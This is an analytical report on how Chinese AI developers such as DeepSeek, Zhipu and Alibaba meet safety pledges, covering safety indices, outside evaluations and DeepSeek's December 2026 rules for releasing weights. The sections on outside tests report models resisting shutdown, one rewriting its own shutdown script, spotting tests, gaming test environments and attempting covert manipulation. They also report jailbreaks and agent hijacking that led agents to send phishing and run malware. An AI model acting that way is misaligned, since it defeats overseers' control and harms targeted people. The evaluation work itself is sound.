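The headline percentages combine nine companies and almost six years of releases, so they are not compliance rates for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. One of the nine, Moonshot, was not among the first signatories of the Chinese pledges, and a model released in 2022 could not have broken a pledge made in December 2024.

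Reasoning models give a rough indication of how much companies have disclosed since the pledges, because Chinese developers released nearly all of these models from late 2024 onward, mostly after the pledges. SecurityLab reports that 93% of them had no published safety results. For all releases since 2021, the share was 94.9%. If the pledges had made companies markedly more open, the gap should be much bigger. The comparison is crude because reasoning models are also more capable than the average release, but they therefore deserve more testing, which makes the small gap look worse.

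### What the count leaves out

Companies may test in private, as the SemiAnalysis researchers acknowledged, so a low rate of publication does not mean a low rate of testing. A search of public documents would also miss anything the signatories reported to CAICT.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* mentions an anonymous source who claimed that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release but doesn't disclose it. The essay puts the chance that DeepSeek runs such tests to the highest current standard at less than one in five. Neither the claim nor the estimate is strong evidence, but outsiders have very little else to go on, which is a problem for a company that promised transparency.

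The count also gives every release the same weight. If Alibaba released a family of eight Qwen models in different sizes and published a careful safety report on the largest, SemiAnalysis would record one release with a result and seven without, even though the report covered the model most likely to be dangerous. The 31 releases counted as having a result may, on the other hand, overstate the companies' safety work, because a single refusal score can satisfy the definition as easily as a month of work by biologists.

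SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way, so there is no comparable American figure. Lianhe Zaobao notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their main frontier models. If SemiAnalysis had included every small or specialised American model since 2021, the American rate might also be low, though probably not as low as 1.1% at launch.

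In the Chinese pledges, companies promise to disclose potential risks but not to publish test scores, so a paragraph of warnings could be enough. For most of the 813 releases, judging whether the company broke its promise therefore requires checking what else it wrote about the model.

SemiAnalysis's findings on what companies published about important models are more useful than the percentages. Of the nine sets of results that were ready at launch, only four dealt with behavioural safety, meaning how the model responds to harmful requests. Only three included any test of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, according to SecurityLab. No major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability results covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control for a frontier text model, Lianhe Zaobao reports. Zhipu came closest with its results for GLM-5.3.

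This last finding holds however one counts minor models, and it concerns the severe risks that the Seoul pledges were written to address. A company that had measured all three could have published a summary without the details that would help an attacker.

### DeepSeek's safety report in *Nature*

DeepSeek published a substantial safety evaluation of R1, an important model, about eight months after releasing it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Nature* that September, describes how the company trained the model. The supplementary material includes tests on public safety benchmarks, on DeepSeek's own questions, in several languages and against jailbreaks.

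The DeepSeek team rated the safety of R1 itself as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It acknowledged that jailbreaks could get the model to produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's better reasoning could make such plans more workable. It also warned that people could weaken the model's protections by training it further.

The safety rating rose considerably with DeepSeek's risk-control system switched on, but that system protects only the hosted service, and DeepSeek had already posted R1's weights in January 2025. The evaluation was therefore useful to researchers and people deciding whether to keep using R1, but it came far too late to inform debate about whether DeepSeek should release the weights.

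DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledges a month before it released R1 in January, but the technical report issued with the model had no safety section comparable to the one in the journal version. Journal referees could ask for more information, which may have done more for disclosure in this case than the pledges did.

These tests mostly measure whether a model gives harmful answers, not how much a determined person could achieve with them. A company would need to know the latter to apply a threshold for biological weapons.

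### The safety and transparency indices

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader than a count of test results. For the July 2026 edition, its staff used public documents and a questionnaire to gather evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, without fixed weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, where 4.0 is an A.

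| Company | Signed in Seoul | Public framework by June 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | B- | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C+ | C | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | F | D- | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
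| xAI | Yes | Yes | D- | D | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

Zhipu and DeepSeek have both slipped from the overall D they each had in the previous edition, in winter 2025, while Alibaba stayed at D-. All three failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders took part in them. The reviewers found almost nothing to assess in this category, consistent with what SemiAnalysis found a few months later.

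The scores in the table don't divide neatly by country. Mistral scored below all three Chinese companies and xAI below two of them, and even Anthropic only got a C+. Signing the Seoul commitments also made very little difference among the lower-scoring companies. Zhipu, which signed, and Alibaba, which didn't, have overall scores 0.01 points apart.

That near-tie partly reflects how the Future of Life Institute presented the evidence. Its material on safety frameworks presented Mistral's record alongside the Seoul pledges, but presented the records of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba alongside the Chinese ones. Reviewers of that area therefore saw the weaker of Zhipu's two pledges. The material also attributes wording on misuse in "frontier fields" to all three Chinese companies. That wording comes from the July 2025 revision, and it is not clear that any of them signed it.

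The reviewers considered Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and gave it some credit for its incident response arrangements. They found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Alibaba has safety staff in both the Qwen team and the group's security department. The reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba slightly better grades for frameworks than DeepSeek because of their safety teams. The Chinese pledges specifically require a safety team, so this is modest evidence that the two companies are meeting that requirement.

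Some of the low marks for information sharing should carry less weight, because a Chinese developer could be very open with its users and still lose marks on four of the ten indicators in that area. Two of the four concern the G7's reporting scheme and the European Union's code of practice, and China belongs to neither body. The other two reward a company for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing the 2025 superintelligence statement, which the institute organised.

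The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It also suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments because they expect the government to set the rules, so it gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. This explanation is a reasonable defence of DeepSeek and Alibaba, but a weaker one of Zhipu, which made voluntary commitments in Seoul and then did not follow through.

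The companies could fill the gaps by answering the 2026 questionnaire. Zhipu did, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not, as Axios also reported. None of the three Chinese companies has published a policy protecting staff who report safety problems, and of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have. Such reports are another way outsiders might learn about private tests.

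Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a company reveals about how it builds its models and what happens after release. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering areas such as training data and computing power. The average score was about 40. IBM led with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14. DeepSeek and Alibaba, both included for the first time, scored below the average, and Zhipu was not in the sample. DeepSeek's score shows that a company can publish its model weights without being open in other ways. Anyone can download and run R1, but the download doesn't list what DeepSeek trained it on or which dangers the company looked for before releasing it.

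## What outside tests of their models found

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outside evaluators can download and test the model without asking permission, as the US government has done with models from DeepSeek and Zhipu. Other testers pay to use the public API. Both kinds of testing provide some of the information missing from the companies' own publications, and the most useful results show how a model behaves without its guardrails.

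### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, covers the widest range of severe risks of the outside tests. DeepSeek commissioned it, but Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two agreed the fee in advance, so it did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings.

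Concordia AI's assessment covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It compares the August 2026 version of V4 Pro, DeepSeek's flagship, with the April version, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and best open models.

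The model can still help users find and exploit security flaws, though it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beats human baselines on some biology benchmarks and may help with troubleshooting laboratory work and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It has extensive chemistry knowledge, but less than other models in the comparison. Its attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoids persuasion on harmful topics much more often than the April version did, but clearly less often than the other models.

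A company with the kind of biological threshold the Seoul pledges require would have to follow up on the biology result. A high benchmark score doesn't prove that the model could help a novice complete a dangerous step, but practical laboratory help is closer to that than textbook knowledge is.

Concordia AI also scored how safely the model behaved, out of 100. When testers attacked its safeguards, adapting their attempts as they went, the scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points, depending on the risk area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

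The last figure matters because the guardrails run on the company's servers and don't come with the downloaded weights. Suppose a model scores 85 in one risk area in ordinary use, 35 under attack, and 65 under attack with guardrails. An attacker using the hosted service faces a model that scores 65, while one who has downloaded the weights has a model that scores 35. These numbers are invented, but the 30-point difference is within the range that Concordia AI measured.

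Even the hosted service did not recover all of the loss. In the area where guardrails helped least, they restored 18.2 points, which is less than half of the smallest loss if both figures use the same scale.

The unguarded scores probably also understate what a determined attacker could do with the weights. Concordia AI had black-box access, so it sent questions through an API and studied the answers without altering the model. V4 Pro therefore kept its training to refuse dangerous requests, which someone with the weights can weaken or remove. Criminals who download V4 Pro have no reason to add guardrails, though these results are a good reason for a hospital or a bank to add its own.

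With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models in the study. The difference in its safety with and without guardrails supports treating hosted services and open weights separately, as DeepSeek's December 2026 policy does.

The assessment appeared more than three months after the version it covers, too late to affect that release. By contrast, Tencent worked with the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI to test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

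### Tests that DeepSeek did not pay for

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, had published tests of a smaller DeepSeek model in October. It ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017 through the public API and received no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The tests ran from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released the model on the 17th, so the earlier tests presumably covered the older V4 models that Fangcun AI used for comparison.

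The quick turnaround was valuable because people were already using the model heavily. In the week after its release, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, and processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there.

Fangcun AI tested whether an agent running on the model would exceed its user's instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. The new model did better than earlier V4 systems in several of these tests. Concordia AI found the August V4 Pro substantially safer than the April one. The two groups tested different models, so neither confirmed the other's numbers, but Fangcun AI found improvement without being paid by DeepSeek.

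On loss of control, both groups found that DeepSeek's models sometimes resisted being shut down. Both also cautioned that the models often recognised they were being tested, so the results may not reflect their behaviour in normal use.

The US government's first evaluation of DeepSeek was much harsher. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

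When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

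These figures are more than a year old and describe models that DeepSeek has since replaced. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the hijacking figure in the present tense, as a fact about DeepSeek-based agents in general, even though DeepSeek had released V4 Pro by then. The 2025 evaluation is good evidence of how little protection DeepSeek's models had in the year after it signed the Chinese pledges, but it can't replace a test of the current models.

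### How evaluators measure a lag in months

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek again in spring 2026, testing the capabilities of the April V4 Pro but not its safeguards. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own reported results had suggested a lag of about two months.

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing, to turn test scores into months. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so the chance is even when capability equals difficulty. The evaluators estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together from a large table of results. They then draw a trend line through successive leading American models and find when it passed the Chinese model's level.

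V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than ten times V4 Pro's. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. Two of them were not public, which gave developers less opportunity to train on the answers. These precautions make CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag more credible than DeepSeek's estimate of two months, though a lag in general ability is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

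The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a shorter lag when it looked only at cyberattacks. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it, and GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2's lag was closer to seven months, and V4 Pro did worse. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

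UK AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the older Anthropic models in the comparison and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with either Anthropic model. Repeated attempts might let a weaker model do more damage than you would expect from its average score.

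### Zhipu's models and cyberattacks

The US government's test of GLM-5.2 is the closest to what someone who downloads the model would experience. CAISI staff downloaded the weights for *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and ran them on CAISI's own servers without adding guardrails, but they ran the American comparison models with the guardrails that ordinary customers get.

GLM-5.2 did better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers tried public jailbreaks, and no publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It never refused the ten tasks that involved writing exploits (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The model seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound criminal, but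 this is of limited use because the same work can look like ordinary security research.

This comparison is useful to someone choosing between a hosted American model and a Chinese model run on their own machines. It is a poor measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse, because the American results include guardrails and Zhipu's do not. CAISI notes that tests through Zhipu's own API might have produced different results. It also treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only prompting and did not modify the model.

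Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a useful comparison because Moonshot was not among the first signatories of either set of pledges. The British and American institutes tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. Offering a model as a hosted service first therefore gives outsiders a chance to find problems before the developer irreversibly releases the weights, although a week is a short time for testing.

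The institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about twenty machines. The 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack or the exploit tasks. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse exploit tasks either, although its developer, Zhipu, had signed both sets of pledges. The pledges made no visible difference to this behaviour, but two models are too few for a general conclusion.

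Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August and was much stronger at this kind of work. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body, tested it on ExploitBench, a benchmark built from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how much control its exploit gains. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of control on eight flaws, GLM-5.2 on none, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one.

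Several evaluators have used this benchmark, so readers can check their results against one another. The table gives each score as a percentage of the available points.

| Model | US government (CAISI, except GLM-5.3) | Joint test (UK AISI and CAISI) | Japanese institute (日本時事新聞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 21.4% | 24% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | – | 32% | – |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | About 61%, best of three attempts | – | 52.1%, one attempt |
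| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | – | 32.6% |

日本時事新聞 also reports the American score for GLM-5.3 and Zhipu's own figure of about 54%. The American and Japanese evaluators and Zhipu thus agree fairly closely about the model's abilities, which countries might have disputed. Between June and August, the best score for a Chinese open-weight model on this benchmark more than doubled.

The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. The model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer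 and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They did the work for Anthropic, which sells competing models.

NIST estimated that GLM-5.3 trails closed models by around four months on cyber tasks, AsiaOne reports. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap at six to seven months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Both rank GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model on cyber tasks.

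### The thinner evidence on Qwen

Outsiders have tested Alibaba's models less thoroughly for severe risks. Concordia AI's comparison did not include a Qwen model. A NIST evaluation of another Moonshot model includes Qwen only when comparing how closely models' answers follow the Chinese Communist Party line, which is largely unrelated to weapons or hacking risks.

The most relevant public test comes from CAICT, the think tank that runs the alliance behind the Chinese pledges. In July 2025 it released safety results for 15 models used for coding: nine from Qwen, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

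CAICT anonymised most of its results, so the high-risk models could belong to any of the three companies. But 11 of the 15 models were medium or high risk, and only six of the 15 came from DeepSeek and Zhipu, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. That is a poor result from a government-linked tester with no obvious wish to embarrass Alibaba, although problems with code may have little bearing on biological weapons. CAICT planned another round of tests for June and July 2026 and invited companies to register, so a developer could presumably avoid an unflattering result by not registering.

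In May, the security vendor F5 (2026) tested eight open Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. The largest scored 92.37 on F5's security index, and the two smallest scored below 2. F5 sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the spread in scores suggests that a single safety rating for "Qwen" would mean very little. The smallest models are also the least able to help with difficult tasks.

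### How far to trust the numbers

A fault in the Japanese institute's test software initially made GLM-5.3, the most capable open hacking model available, look almost harmless. In the first run, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor. Staff checked the logs and found that it had never submitted its work for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After they corrected how the software handled the model's reasoning, the average rose to 8.34.

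Models can also score well without having the skill a test is meant to measure. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to, and Concordia AI noticed that V4 Pro had some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. The flaws used in ExploitBench are all public, so the solutions may have been in a model's training data. A high score there therefore doesn't show that a model can find new flaws.

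Real systems are harder to attack than those used in these tests. The Japanese institute ran its exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine alone, without the protections around it in a working browser. The British and American simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it contained a deliberately planted route in. Biology tests are at least as far from measuring actual harm. CAISI recorded whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

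UK AISI, however, thinks its results slightly understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Someone with the weights can spend months doing that, using tools and training that no evaluator tried. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence for an open model than for a closed one, which its developer can still change.

Evaluators also have interests. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, which presumably hopes for more commissions from Chinese developers. The fee didn't depend on the outcome, and interference was banned. Those terms address the most direct forms of pressure, but not a tester's wish to be hired again. Still, Concordia reported that safety scores fell by up to 65 points, which suggests it wasn't trying to flatter its client.

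National interest is a more obvious problem on the American side. CAISI's duties include assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems", and NIST quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introducing the 2025 evaluation with the claim that "American AI dominates". The CNAS report calls Chinese models a serious threat to national security and recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced release. The technical results are less partisan. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open models. Lutnick's claim is a reason to check the results tables before relying on the press release, but it doesn't explain a difference as large as 94% against 8%.

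### Where Chinese and American evaluators agree

Chinese and American evaluators differ most on politics, where the same answers could help a DeepSeek model on one country's test and hurt it on the other's. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. According to ChinAI, CAICT and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group tested R1 for nearly the opposite and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk.

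Chinese and American evaluators agree much more on severe risks. Concordia AI and CAISI both place V4 Pro behind the best American models, and Concordia AI also places it behind the best open ones. Evaluators in both countries have found that deliberate attacks greatly weaken the safeguards of Chinese models. CAICT reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model tripled under attack.

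They also agree that a model can lag behind and still be unsafe. Concordia AI warns that weaker dangerous capabilities don't necessarily make a model less risky in use, especially when its weights are open and it has no outside guardrails. CNAS, which is far more hostile to Chinese AI, argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones.

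## DeepSeek's December 2026 rules for releasing weights

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published rules on its website for deciding which models it will release the weights of, in the twelve-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. By the next day it had taken the document down, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which worked from copies that social media users had saved. DeepSeek may only have wanted to correct or move the file. Until it reappears, though, the rules are better evidence of what DeepSeek intended in early December than of a current commitment.

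The document is a public summary of an internal framework (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*), so DeepSeek has not published the full rules. The summary is still more than Zhipu or Alibaba had published by June.

DeepSeek begins by restating that it will keep releasing open weights. It argues that they speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves, keep users' data under local control and make society less dependent on any single provider. It says it aims to manage the risks of particular releases while preserving those benefits.

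### Four risk areas and two separate decisions

The policy concerns "systemic risks" that arise from a model's high-impact dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve both legitimate and destructive work, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). DeepSeek names four areas:

- **Cyberattacks**, meaning attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, where a model makes a weapon easier to design, obtain, release or use.
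- **Harmful manipulation**, where a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or a few people whose decisions have large effects.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. 赵 lists copying itself, seeking power, resisting changes to its goals and building other AI systems among the behaviours that count.

This is much more specific than the Chinese pledges, which left the risks undefined. It also leaves out forbidden political content, which Colville suspected was mainly what the signatories meant by "safety".

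In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators must answer three questions in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. Liu explains that the second question is included because a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so poses a different problem from one that deceives them unprompted.

The answer to the third question depends on how people will get the model, so a model approved for DeepSeek's website and API needs separate approval before DeepSeek releases its weights. For example, DeepSeek might find that a model gives useful help with a pathogen but that a filter catches nearly all such requests. It could then offer the hosted service and withhold the weights.

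Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas with the service's guardrails switched off. This is the most important test for downloaded models, and a company that tested only its hosted product could easily skip it. It is still milder than what an attacker can do, because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. A stricter test would also use further training to try to remove those refusals.

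DeepSeek also plans to assess its models during training and at major updates. If a safety measurement falls unexpectedly, staff are supposed to trace the cause and change the training data, training method or detection systems.

### The three levels

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models offered through APIs. It then gives the model a level in each risk area. The model's overall ranking does not affect these levels.

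| Level in a risk area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek needs before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open model | The ordinary safety assessment, including tests without guardrails |
| L2 | Matches or passes the best open model, but not the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
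| L3 | Matches or passes the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

A red-line analysis assesses how far the remaining risk is from a level that DeepSeek considers unacceptable regardless of what other companies have done. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can pause, substitute a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

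At L2, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that still work after release. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one candidate, because everyone who downloads the model gets a version trained on the filtered data. A phased release might mean hosting the model for some weeks before publishing its weights.

Another safeguard is that licences and acceptable-use terms should cover every kind of harm the policy identifies, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. But DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which forbids no uses, and ChinaTechNews reports that the company is keeping that licence. To apply this safeguard, DeepSeek would have to change the licence or attach separate terms, and neither would do much to deter someone planning a biological attack.

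A new AI ethics committee of at least seven people, with a chair and two vice-chairs, approves L2 and L3 releases. Its members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts "when necessary" (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026). The committee also receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and reviews major changes to the policy.

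ChinaTechNews also reports that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases. This separation is sensible, but it ends at the committee, where product staff and managers presumably vote on whether to release something they have spent months building. A committee of insiders can still be useful because it forces someone to put a decision on the record, but a permanent outside member would make it more credible.

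### Three models under the rules

Concordia AI found that the August version of DeepSeek's flagship, V4 Pro 0813, had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open models in every area it tested. Assuming the comparison would have come out the same way in August, the model would be L1 in every area. DeepSeek could then have released the weights after an ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis or a committee vote.

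That result assumes the levels grade capability alone, as Liu and Yicai Global describe them. 程 describes L1 as having lower *risk* than the best open model, which could change the result. Concordia AI found V4 Pro clearly more likely than the other models to attempt persuasion on harmful topics. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model also tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of Concordia's tests without guardrails, compared with 12% with filters on. If such behaviour counts towards the level, V4 Pro might be L2 for manipulation or loss of control. Otherwise, it matters only in the ordinary assessment, where DeepSeek has more discretion.

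Now take a model that is unremarkable overall but very good at hacking. The scores in this table are invented.

| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 55 | 75 | 40 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 70 | 35 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 65 | 30 | L1 |

The new model averages about 47, below the 52.5 average of the best open scores, so a rule based on general ability would allow its release. DeepSeek's rules would instead apply their strictest conditions, because an L3 in one area is enough to trigger them. DeepSeek could publish the weights only if its analysis showed that the risk from cyberattacks was still some distance below the red line. It might still sell access through its own service, after the separate assessment for that channel. Grading each area separately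 is probably the policy's best feature, since attackers need a model to be good at only one thing.

The third example shows how a model's level can fall even though the model stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek graded cyberattack ability only on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for known browser flaws, and had a model that scored 45% in early August 2026. The highest-scoring open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had scored 32% in the joint British and American test. If the leading closed models scored well above 45%, DeepSeek's model would be L2 and would need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

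Then Zhipu releases the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored 52% in the Japanese institute's test. DeepSeek's model is now weaker than the best open model, so it drops to L1. Both requirements disappear after a few weeks, even though DeepSeek has not made the model any safer.

### A limit that moves with the competition

There is a decent argument for letting this happen. Someone who wants to attack a company's network and can already download GLM-5.3 gains little from a weaker model. If DeepSeek withholds its model, the attacker uses Zhipu's, and researchers and businesses that wanted DeepSeek's lose out. On this view, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger that one more release adds to what is already available. A fixed limit would ignore marginal risk and could lead DeepSeek to withhold a model that made no practical difference.

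The argument is strongest when the two models are close substitutes, which they often aren't. A model with a lower average score can be better at the one step where an attacker is stuck. This is a particular worry for chemical and biological risks, which DeepSeek grades as a single area although they involve different skills. A weaker model may also refuse fewer requests, cost less to run or fit on a smaller computer. DeepSeek's rules compare models' strength in an area, which doesn't directly measure any of these differences.

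A larger problem arises when each company measures its model against the last release. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack ability. A company publishes one that scores 65 and reasonably argues that it is only slightly more dangerous than what people already have. The next company compares its 70 with the 65, and the one after that compares its 75 with the 70. Each step is small, but within a few releases anyone can download a model that every one of these companies might have refused to publish at the start.

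DeepSeek's own caution can't keep its L1 limit from loosening, because the limit depends on whichever developer is least careful. If Moonshot published a dangerous model, DeepSeek's rules would immediately allow it to release more. This is a practical concern because the leading open-weight model changes often. In November 2024 a senior Anthropic employee described a Tencent model as possibly the best open-weight model in the world (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). DeepSeek's R1 came out two months later, and by the summer of 2026 Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were competing for the lead.

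The boundary between L2 and L3 moves too. If the leading closed models improve from 80 to 100, a model that scores 85 falls from L3 to L2 even if nobody releases any weights. The Seoul definition of a frontier model has the same weakness.

The standard can also become stricter. If Alibaba and Zhipu withheld the weights of their best models, the best open model would stop improving, and DeepSeek's next model would reach L2 sooner. In effect, the rule makes DeepSeek's caution rise and fall with that of its rivals, as it might under an agreement with them, though they have made no such agreement.

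### What the red lines add

The fixed part of the policy comes from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published. According to 观察者网, DeepSeek's red-line analysis draws on this framework and covers five classes of red line across the four risk areas. The fifth class probably comes from counting chemical and biological weapons separately, as Concordia AI does in its tests.

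The framework defines a risk along three dimensions: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, the ability to write working exploits may be well short of a red line in a monitored hosted service used by vetted security staff, but might cross one if a criminal group used downloaded weights against hospitals. The three dimensions do not include what rivals have released, so in principle a red line does not move as other open models improve.

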